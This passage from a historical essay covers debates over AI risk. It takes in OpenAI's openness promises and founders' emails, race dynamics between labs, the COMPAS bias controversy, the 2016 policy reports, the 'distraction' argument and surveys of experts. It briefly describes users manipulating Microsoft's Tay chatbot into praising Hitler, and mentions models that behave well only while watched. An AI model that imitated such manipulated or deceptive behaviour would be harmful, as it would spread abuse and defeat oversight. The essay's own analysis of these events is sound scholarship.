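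OpenAI's written promise was weaker than what Altman had said. OpenAI would share any patents, but it would only "strongly encourage" researchers to publish. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely", which had left room to hold something back. Reporters understandably repeated the stronger promise, given Altman's statements. Higginbotham (2015) wrote that OpenAI would make any advances public, and Levy wrote in an opening paragraph, reposted by pbokelly (2015) in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking*, that OpenAI vowed to publish its results.

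Not everyone saw a problem for OpenAI to solve. A Fortune columnist (2015) was unafraid of intelligent machines because history suggested to him that people eventually harness technology.

### Should anyone give it away?

Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander published an objection, *Should AI Be Open?*, on his blog. He supposed that there might be a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from well below human ability to far above it within days or weeks, and that a safe AI would be harder to build than an unsafe one. Open publication would give careful and careless developers the same designs, but only the careful ones would stop to test them, so the most careless person with enough computers would move fastest. Alexander allowed that openness would be the better policy if AI improved slowly and people could control it easily. He and Musk disagreed largely about whether an AI that nobody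 controlled was more dangerous than one that a few people controlled.

Bostrom's paper, which circulated in 2016, is more cautious. He expected openness to do good in the short term, because free software costs little to copy and more people can use it. He worried about the last stage of a race to build superintelligence, when a developer with a small lead could not pause, or accept a safety measure that made its AI much slower, without losing that lead. He thanked all three founders of DeepMind for comments. DeepMind had an obvious stake in the question, but his argument applies to whichever developer is ahead.

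He also doubted Altman's expectation that many AIs would keep one another in check. If developers all worked from the same published code, their systems might share the same flaw. Even a balance among AIs might not help people. He pointed out that competition among early humans did little to protect the other human-like species alive at the time.

Free code does not give everyone equal power. Bostrom argued that once everyone has the same algorithms, whoever has the most computers has the advantage. This is the strongest objection to Musk's version of the case, because a student and Google could download the same program, but only Google could run it on a hundred thousand processors.

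In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) looked for a compromise in which developers would share papers and data but not all the code needed to run a human-level system. They might publish the code that defines the system's objective, so that outsiders could check it, and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it. This would make sense for a system whose designers had written down its goal, but today's language models have no separate part that defines their objective.

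Other critics thought it odd that someone who feared AI would fund it. Robert Atkinson of ITIF made this complaint about Musk a month after the launch. Musk answered that AI, like any powerful technology, could do both good and harm. In an April 2016 reply for *The New York Times*, preserved in the online compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that people should make sure no one company or person controlled it, and that this "is why we created OpenAI".

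This is consistent if advanced AI is coming anyway and the new laboratory would handle it better than the others. But any founder can say the same, and they can't all be right. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted to put more weight on safety, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Each new laboratory was supposed to be more trustworthy than the existing ones.

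### A race between two developers

Suppose the leading developer is 24 months from a very capable AI and its only rival is 36 months away. Suppose too, following an example of Bostrom's, that making the AI safe takes six months after everything else works, and that the rival would skip this step. The leader is 12 months ahead, so it can do the safety work and still finish first.

If the leader publishes its results along the way, the rival does not have to rediscover them and might be ready in month 28, leaving the leader four months. The leader can then launch an AI with two months of safety work still to do, or finish the work and let the rival launch first without having done any. In general, if publishing closes a share *s* of a lead of *L* months, the leader has *L* × (1 − *s*) months left. If the lead is 12 months and the safety work takes six, the leader has time to finish only if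 publishing closes no more than half the lead.

| What the developers do | Leader's margin | Is there time for the safety work? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither publishes | 12 months | Yes |
| The leader publishes, which saves the rival 8 months | 4 months | No |
| The rival publishes, which saves the leader 3 months | 15 months | Yes |
| Neither publishes, but a new laboratory starts 4 months behind the leader | 4 months | Only if the newcomer also stops for safety |

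When a laboratory that is behind publishes its work, it does not reduce the leader's margin and may increase it. OpenAI's founders believed they were well behind DeepMind in 2015, so their early papers probably did little of the harm Bostrom described, although they also helped everyone behind OpenAI. Bostrom thought openness might be fairly harmless while advanced AI was far off, because the information would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. Founding the laboratory was riskier than publishing its papers, because the margin is the leader's distance from the nearest rival that would skip the safety work, and a new competitor can only shrink it or leave it unchanged.

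The example assumes that the leader would spend its extra months on safety. Musk feared a leader that would spend them on taking control, and a 12-month lead is equally useful for that. People who trust the leader should therefore want it to have a longer lead than people who distrust it, and sharing safety methods is the only kind of publishing that can satisfy both groups. If the leader and its rival both knew how to do the safety work in three months, a four-month lead would be enough. OpenAI practiced this kind of openness when it contributed to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

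### What the founders wrote to each other

The private emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begin in May 2015, seven months before OpenAI launched. Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so he would like "someone other than Google" to develop it first.

The announcement did not mention Google. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" owned by a non-profit, and the following month he suggested "an ongoing conversation" about which work to release. Complete openness was therefore never the plan, despite what he told Levy in December.

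On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the risk to the world. This email best shows the gap between the public and private cases. Hassabis had a commercial reason to object as well as a principled one. Early releases of the email hid his name, but a trial document in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that he sent it.

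Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He summarised Alexander's argument fairly and did not dispute it. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup".

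Sutskever's plan was close to one Bostrom had considered, in which a project starts open and closes later. Bostrom saw that if a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, its early openness gives nobody a reason to believe that it will share advanced AI. Brockman was franker with outsiders than Altman had been. In March 2016 he drafted a reply to a fact checker at *Wired* saying that giving research away might not be the best approach in the longer term. By the time it had a staff of 60, OpenAI was promising on its website to distribute the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI or better) rather than the AI itself.

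The emails also show how much the founders thought about winning. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion instead of the $100 million Altman and Brockman had planned, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover any shortfall. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from others. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's staff, and he and Musk raised salaries. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

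In 2017 the founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computers. Emails released in December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) show that they discussed forming a for-profit company, and that Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control and the post of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman refused. They reminded him that he had feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and said it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk replied that he would not fund them to create a start-up, and he left in February 2018. Sutskever and Brockman had applied OpenAI's public argument to one of its own founders, which is some evidence that they believed it.

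Both sides chose what to publish with a lawsuit in mind. OpenAI accused Musk in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) of quoting selectively from Brockman's private journal, but its own selections favour OpenAI. Sutskever's message is unlikely to mislead, though, because it survives in full, along with the email that prompted it and Musk's reply.

### Profits, a lawsuit and closed models

In January 2018 Brockman still wanted OpenAI to "try our best to remain a non-profit". In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and far more later. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

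OpenAI later proposed to end the non-profit's control, but gave up that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it removed the limit on returns and turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors and received about 26 per cent of the shares.

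Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, complaining that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, Fortune (2024) reported. By the time of the trial, he wanted Altman and Brockman removed and up to $150 billion paid to the foundation, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk had put no conditions on his gifts. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it, AP's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) reported. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS. Because the jury decided the case on the filing deadline, it never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

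OpenAI became less open, roughly as Sutskever had said it would. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, citing the risk of misuse. It did not release GPT-3's weights, the numbers in a trained model that anyone needs to run it independently. By 2022 Facebook was offering researchers an open alternative, and Giansiracusa asked whether it had "out-opened" OpenAI. The 2023 report on GPT-4 left out even the model's size, for competitive as well as safety reasons.

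In February 2025, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights (Willison, 2025), though not all his colleagues agreed. That August, OpenAI released two models with open weights, but it has kept its strongest ones closed.

### Openness, racing and the non-profit

People still dispute whether openness is unsafe. Alexander's argument depended on a hard takeoff, which has not happened, so it remains untested. The current debate is about more ordinary dangers, such as hacking. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, notes that AI has become very good at hacking and that nobody can stop criminals from using a model they can download. Defenders of open weights reply that criminals will get such models anyway and that other people can use them for protection. That reply is stronger now that the best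 open models come from China, where an American ban would not reach. Still, the founders had privately accepted the objection to openness for advanced AI within three weeks of the launch, and OpenAI's later conduct is closer to Hassabis's advice than to what Altman said in his interview.

The warning that another laboratory would speed up the race proved correct. OpenAI competed with DeepMind for staff from its first day, and after it released ChatGPT in 2022, Google rushed out its own chatbot within months. Two of OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic and xAI, have founders who came from OpenAI. Somebody else might have started the same race a little later, since Google researchers invented the transformer, the neural network design behind the GPT models. That would partly excuse OpenAI's founders, but it does not show that they had no effect on the pace, and their own reason for starting OpenAI was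 to build advanced AI before Google did.

In 2015, OpenAI's founders said that running it as a non-profit, free from financial obligations, would let them focus on benefiting people. OpenAI now has shareholders, so it no longer has that freedom. The $1 billion it announced would not have prevented this even if all of it had arrived, because the founders came to think they needed billions every year. Whether OpenAI still serves its original purpose is disputed. Its foundation can appoint directors who would put safety before profit, but the last time a board tried to remove the chief executive, he was reinstated within a week.

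## Bias, jobs and the charge that distant risks were a distraction

Ng, Atkinson and the founders of OpenAI disagreed about a danger they all placed in the future. In 2016 a second group of critics argued that AI was already hurting people, and that talk of superintelligence distracted everyone else from this harm.

Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft Research, made the charge that June in the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that the warnings of Musk, Bostrom and others had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and called them "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples included systems that recognise nonwhite faces poorly because their makers trained them mostly on photographs of white people. She ended by noting that the loudest voices on superintelligence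 were affluent white men. Perhaps for them, she wrote, the biggest threat was "an artificially intelligent apex predator", but for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here".

This description fits Hawking, Musk, Gates and Bostrom, but it fits Brooks, Pinker, Kelly and Etzioni equally well, and they thought there was little to fear. It therefore can't explain why some people worried about superintelligence and others did not. It may explain what both groups overlooked, because none of these men was likely to face a judge who had a computer's estimate of how likely he was to commit future crimes.

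Ng had made a similar complaint about work. In 2015 he told *Wired* that universities, companies and governments should be discussing the challenge machines posed to labour, rather than being "distracted by evil killer robots". He had a financial interest in that discussion as a co-founder of Coursera, which sells online courses that a displaced worker might take. Unlike Crawford, he also dismissed a danger to the industry's reputation while drawing attention to a harm the industry would cause, so it is harder to attribute his view to self-interest alone.

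### A score for future crimes

Crawford's best evidence was ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, which Julia Angwin and three colleagues had published a month earlier, in May 2016. They investigated COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that sold it, calculated the scores from 137 questions, such as whether a parent had ever been to prison. None was about race. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

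COMPAS's predictions were correct about 61 per cent of the time, and about equally often for black and white defendants, but the types of error differed between the two groups.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not re-offend | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| Rated lower risk, among those who did re-offend | 47.7% | 28.0% |

When the reporters allowed for criminal history, later offences, age and sex, Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a score that predicted a new crime.

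The scores affected sentencing. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge said Zilly's risk assessment was "about as bad as it could be" and gave him two years in state prison. On appeal, the designer of COMPAS testified that he had not meant it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the scores.

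Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company argued that a high score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica did not deny this, and its own figures showed that about 60 per cent of people rated higher risk went on to re-offend, whether they were black or white.

Both sides had calculated correctly. Suppose a court uses the program to score two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 people in the first group will re-offend but only 300 in the second. The program flags 500 people in the first group, of whom 300 re-offend, and 300 in the second, of whom 180 re-offend. In both groups, 60 per cent of the flags are correct and the program catches 60 per cent of re-offenders. But it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who would not re-offend, or 40 per cent, and only 120 of the 700 in the second, or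 17 per cent. Later in 2016 two teams of researchers independently proved that an imperfect score cannot be fair in both senses when the groups re-offend at different rates.

Crawford had written in the New York Times (2016) that nobody knew why the predictions were so skewed, because the company kept its formulas secret. Defendants who wanted to challenge a score had good reason to object to the secrecy, but publishing the formula would not have closed the gap. The proof does not clear COMPAS of bias either, because the program was predicting arrests, and if police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, black residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour.

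The reporters had also kept too many re-offenders in their two-year sample, as Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. This inflated the overall rate of re-offending but made little difference to the error rates in the table. The legal scholar Melissa Hamilton studied the dispute as a contest of persuasion and described each side's choice of which error to measure as one of its strategies. A defendant who will not re-offend cares most about false alarms, while the judge and the company that sells the score want to know how likely a high-scoring defendant is to re-offend.

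### Tay

Microsoft had supplied another example on 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol. It released Tay, a chatbot designed to talk like an American teenager, on Twitter and let it learn from its conversations with users. Some users set out to teach it abuse, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Within a day it was praising Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it and apologised. The company said it had tested Tay under many conditions but had overlooked this kind of attack.

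Tay belongs on both lists of dangers, though it hurt nobody as badly as COMPAS hurt Zilly. It was racist, the problem Crawford was writing about. It was also a learning system that behaved well in the laboratory and then did something its makers hadn't intended, which was Stuart Russell's subject.

### The Stanford and White House reports

Two official bodies had to decide that autumn how much attention to give each kind of danger. AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) came from a 17-member Stanford panel that included Brooks and Etzioni but nobody from the institutes that studied long-term risk. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", but it expected AI to disrupt work as machines assisted or replaced people.

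The word "imminent" matters because the panel's task was to describe a typical North American city in 2030, excluding military uses, so a danger that might arrive in 2050 was outside its scope. Russell told MIT Technology Review, in a story reposted by gotcha!, that he agreed with the sentence. He objected to the panel's dismissal of superhuman machines in general.

The panel was more balanced on bias than either Crawford or Northpointe. AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future* warned that AI could deepen existing prejudice, but added that people are biased too, and that software might make fairer decisions about who gets a loan or goes to jail. It also noted that American computer crime law was unclear about whether outsiders could take apart a company's system to examine it, and asked for more money for research on AI's social effects.

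The White House published its own report on 12 October, after a series of public workshops. Crawford had helped to organise one of them, and she lists among her publications a report that she, Meredith Whittaker and others submitted to the White House science office. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described an intelligence explosion that could leave humans extinct, but concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Officials argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. They thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and to fund some research on the rest.

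MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quoted this passage for readers who mostly held the opposite priorities. The officials' argument was reasonable for 2016. They thought it very unlikely that machines would match people in general ability within 20 years, and that far ahead a government can do little except fund research, hire people who understand the subject and watch for signs of change. Their report recommended all three. But the argument gets weaker as machines improve, because a government might then limit the largest training runs, which it would have no reason to do unless it believed in the danger.

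In December 2016 the White House published a separate report on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*. The president's economists estimated that 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4 per cent of those paying more than $40.

Eight days after the October report, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo, who had sat on the Stanford panel, repeated the charge in *Nature*. *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. This may have been true of researchers, but it did not describe officials well. The White House had just cited ProPublica's investigation, given present harms far more pages than superintelligence, and told federal agencies to check that any AI they used to make decisions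 about people was fair.

### What "distraction" means

The charge contains three claims. The first is that attention is limited, so worry about extinction crowds out worry about bias or jobs. The second is that money and policy follow the more dramatic worry. The third is that frightening predictions serve the people who make them. Jaron Lanier and the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued this claim about motives at greater length.

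Any of these three claims could be true without the others. For example, voters might care about both dangers while a minister funds only one. Even if all three were true, Bostrom might still be right about superintelligence, because a warning can distract people from other problems and still be correct.

Crowding out also requires a scarce resource. Musk's $10 million was scarce, but it would not obviously have gone to research on sentencing software if he had never read Bostrom. It was also small compared with the American government's spending on unclassified AI research, which was about $1.1 billion in 2015 and mostly paid for making AI more capable. If work on bias was short of money, that budget was a much larger potential source than Musk's donation.

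### One fault, two sizes

A common reply to Crawford is that present and distant harms have the same causes, so work on either helps with both. The White House officials supported this view on technical grounds, writing that "the challenges of fairness and safety are related" because in both cases engineers are trying to avoid unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that they have avoided it.

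They illustrated this with an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. A company trains a program to spot false names among its users. The program learns that a first name nobody else has is more likely to be invented, which is true on average. It then rejects people from a small ethnic group, whose real names are rare in the data only because the group is small. Nobody was prejudiced, and the data was representative. The program did well on the measure its designers chose, but that measure left out something they cared about. Russell's factory, which lets pollution rise because pollution isn't part of its score, fails in the same way.

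Some remedies also apply to both present harms and distant risks. Testing before release might have caught the problems with Tay, and companies now test models for dangerous abilities with a similar aim. Musk's gift funded Manuela Veloso's project on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, but that work was also relevant to defendants with high COMPAS scores, who lacked an explanation for them.

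*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds a different connection, which doesn't require superintelligence. It suggests ways existing AI systems could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. On this view, some present harms are early stages of the distant ones, and Crawford's subject differs from Bostrom's partly in how far ahead one follows the consequences.

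The reply goes too far when people use it to claim there is nothing to choose between. Checking a scoring tool's errors by race does not show whether a model behaves well only while people are watching it. A rule that developers must report their largest training runs would not have helped Zilly, since COMPAS could have run on an ordinary office computer. Sometimes the right remedy for a biased program is to stop using it, which requires a court decision but no AI safety research.

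### Ten thousand readers of headlines

Both sides argued about distraction for years without measuring it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

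They divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would not vary between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

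The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised one measure of that concern. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. It is the best evidence for distraction in the data, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The estimate there was a rise of 0.11, and the published figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise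 of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one would be hard to reconcile with that result.

Hoes was unsympathetic to the warnings, which she called "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* called her phrase "beyond obnoxious" but accepted the result, arguing that any bias she had should have pushed it the other way. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion should not be "either-or".

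The experiments can't show how worry about one danger affects the money spent on the other. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a foundation that spends $6 million of its $10 million on one has only $4 million left for the other. The participants also weren't legislators, who have a limited number of days to pass laws. The main comparison was with people who had read no headlines. Because the researchers handed out the headlines, the experiments couldn't detect the harm done if an editor drops a story about sentencing software to make room for one about extinction.

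### The quarrel of 2023

Critics repeated the charge more loudly after the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. In June, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That summer, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* that real harms should come first, and complained that too much of the research behind AI policy came from company laboratories or from academics with industry funding.

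*Big bang, low bar* answered the *Nature* editorial. Its author, the philosopher Huw Price, had a stake in the debate because he had helped found the Cambridge centre for existential risk. The title refers to the principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less evidence people should need before they take it seriously. That is a good reason to study extinction, but it doesn't determine how much of the available money should go to studying it.

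Politicians also addressed both worries together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination by software used in housing and public benefits as well as the largest training runs. Two days later Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke in London, on the first day of a British summit about the dangers of the most advanced AI. She described a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" If anything, the attention to extinction had given her a larger audience for her point about present harms.

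The argument was still common enough in 2025 for Swoboda and colleagues to examine it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, calls the question contested. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that individuals are distracted, but says the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain an open question. It contrasts their result with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave documented harms less visible.

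### Attention and money

The claim that worry about extinction crowds out worry about present harms is wrong about the public. People who read the frightening headlines went on worrying about bias, misinformation and jobs. It is less clear whether the claim is wrong about researchers, but ProPublica's investigation helped to start the field of fairness in machine learning. A conference on the subject has met every year since 2018, including the years when warnings of extinction became most common. Crawford could reply that the field would have grown faster without those warnings, and there is no way to test that.

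People still dispute whether money and policy follow the more dramatic worry, because the evidence differs from country to country. Britain fits the charge best. In 2023 its government put £100 million into a taskforce that soon concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models. That October the government offered up to £400,000 for projects to reduce bias in AI. When ministers renamed the taskforce's successor the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would not deal with bias.

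The charge that distant risks were a distraction fits American law poorly. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in May 2024, more than a year before California passed its law on catastrophic risks, though Colorado later postponed its law. Most of the European Union's AI Act also concerns present uses. Private donors have supported both causes. In January 2017 a group of foundations and technology investors announced $27 million for work on the ethics and governance of AI, nearly four times what the Future of Life Institute had given out in its first round. In October 2025 ten foundations promised $500 million over five years, largely for work on AI's present effects on people's lives.

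The setbacks to work on bias in Washington came from the Trump administration, not from people worried about extinction. When President Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended its measures against discrimination as well as its rule on training runs. In July 2025 his administration told the federal standards agency to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk.

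## Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell on what AI researchers believed

People on both sides of these disputes claimed that AI researchers agreed with them. Ramez Naam and Scott Alexander had each listed some who did in 2015, but a few people picked for their opinions can't show what the rest of a field thinks. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni published a survey that he thought settled the matter, but Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that he had asked the wrong question.

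### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Etzioni criticised an earlier survey that Bostrom had used in *Superintelligence*. Müller and Bostrom (2016) give the full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to about 550 people in four groups and got 170 replies (31 per cent). They asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. They then asked people to assume that such a machine would exist and divide 100 per cent among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

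| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of "on balance bad" | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association for AI | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
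| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Müller had organised the first conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the others. People from these conferences sent 115 of the 170 replies. Without their replies, the average estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe falls from 18 per cent to about 7. The groups differed much less over dates.

Researchers had long been divided over the danger. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the others thought it substantial.

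### One question to 193 fellows

In March 2016 the AAAI, the main professional association of AI researchers, sent a question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reprints the wording. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 per cent) replied. None chose "in the next 10 years", six (7.5 per cent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 per cent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 per cent) chose "never".

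Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review on 20 September under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He added the last two answers together and wrote that 92.5 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Etzioni also criticised Bostrom's survey for relying on data collected in Greece and for giving neither response rates nor the wording of questions, though Müller and Bostrom's full paper gives both. He was right to distrust the combined figures, given where most of the replies came from. But he did not mention the most-cited authors, whose answers Bostrom had reported separately and who were the group most like the fellows Etzioni surveyed.

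In part of the article, Etzioni questioned whether philosophers were qualified to measure risk. He wrote that this was "the province of actuarial science", and that "actuarial philosopher" seemed an oxymoron. Etzioni was not an actuary either, and his own evidence came from one multiple-choice question, not an actuarial study.

The article was milder than its headline. Etzioni listed "the potential risk of superintelligence" among many valid concerns about AI, and concluded only that the data did not support predictions that superintelligence would arrive on the foreseeable horizon. Editors often write headlines, so he may not have chosen this one, but readers were still likely to remember it. BioEdge, which covers bioethics, introduced the survey by asking whether its readers would live long enough for a superintelligent AI to enslave them. Like the question Etzioni had asked the fellows,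 this one was about timing.

### The reply of 2 November

Dafoe and Russell answered in MIT Technology Review six weeks later. Their main objection was that Etzioni had not asked anybody whether AI was a threat to humanity. They were right, and this alone meant that his evidence did not support the headline.

Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom had asked researchers about the effect of human-level AI. More than half of the most-cited authors who replied to him gave at least a 15 per cent chance that it would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is weaker evidence of existential worry than it sounds, because "on balance bad" could mean mass unemployment, and on average these authors thought an "on balance bad" outcome more likely than a catastrophe.

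They next argued that a person who expects superintelligence in more than 25 years may still worry about it. Russell himself had chosen that answer in Etzioni's survey. Bostrom, who expected later dates than his respondents did, had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's logic people should ignore climate change, since its worst effects are also decades away. The comparison is logically fair, but it doesn't show that the two dangers are equally well established, because scientists could already measure the warming, while nobody had built a superintelligence.

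Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys were "entirely consistent". Suppose a fellow gives superintelligence a 30 per cent chance of arriving within 25 years, a 50 per cent chance of arriving later and a 20 per cent chance of never arriving. She can tick only one box, so she ticks "more than 25 years". If all 80 fellows had thought the same, Etzioni could have reported that nobody expected superintelligence within 25 years, even though each gave it a 30 per cent chance. Suppose she also thinks that a superintelligence, if it arrived, would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. She would put the risk at 3 per cent within 25 years and 8 per cent overall, but Etzioni would still have counted her among the experts who saw no threat.

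The most-cited AI researchers in Bostrom's survey gave median dates of 2024 for a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI and 2050 for a 50 per cent chance. A straight line between those points gives about a 36 per cent chance by 2041, 25 years after Etzioni's survey. The researchers thought superintelligence would probably take longer still, so somebody with these views would also have ticked "more than 25 years".

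A fellow who gave superintelligence a 1 per cent chance within 25 years would have ticked the same box. One respondent commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never", and Etzioni's chart groups him with Russell. The survey therefore cannot show whether the fellows were worried.

The 20 who answered "never" are easier to interpret, since they could hardly fear something they thought impossible. Dafoe and Russell mentioned them only indirectly, by suggesting that Etzioni could equally have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That headline would have been as misleading as the real one, because someone who picks a date is only giving a best guess. In Bostrom's survey, only 4 per cent had said there would never be an even chance of human-level AI. Superintelligence is a higher standard, so the two results may be compatible. But a quarter of the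 fellows had rejected a premise of Bostrom's argument, and Dafoe and Russell passed over this too quickly.

### Who answered

Dafoe and Russell cited only the most-cited authors, which avoided the problem that Slate Star Codex later described as oversampling "experts at weird futurist conferences" but left them with 29 people. "More than half" of 29 is at least 15. The share of the whole group holding that view would be 15 per cent if none of the 71 authors who did not reply agreed, and 86 per cent if all of them did. By the same calculation, between 38 and 97 per cent of Etzioni's fellows would have said "more than 25 years" or "never". A narrower range requires assuming that the people who did not reply thought much like those who did.

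The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom had told the people they invited that Bostrom would use the answers in a book with "Dangers" in its title, which may have attracted some people and put off others. To check for bias, they pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three responded. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier than their colleagues did, but that is too small a sample to show much.

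Others who replied were not clearly on either side. Bart Selman thought the press made too much of superintelligence, but he also signed a comment, reprinted in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, that progress in AI was "both exciting and somewhat concerning".

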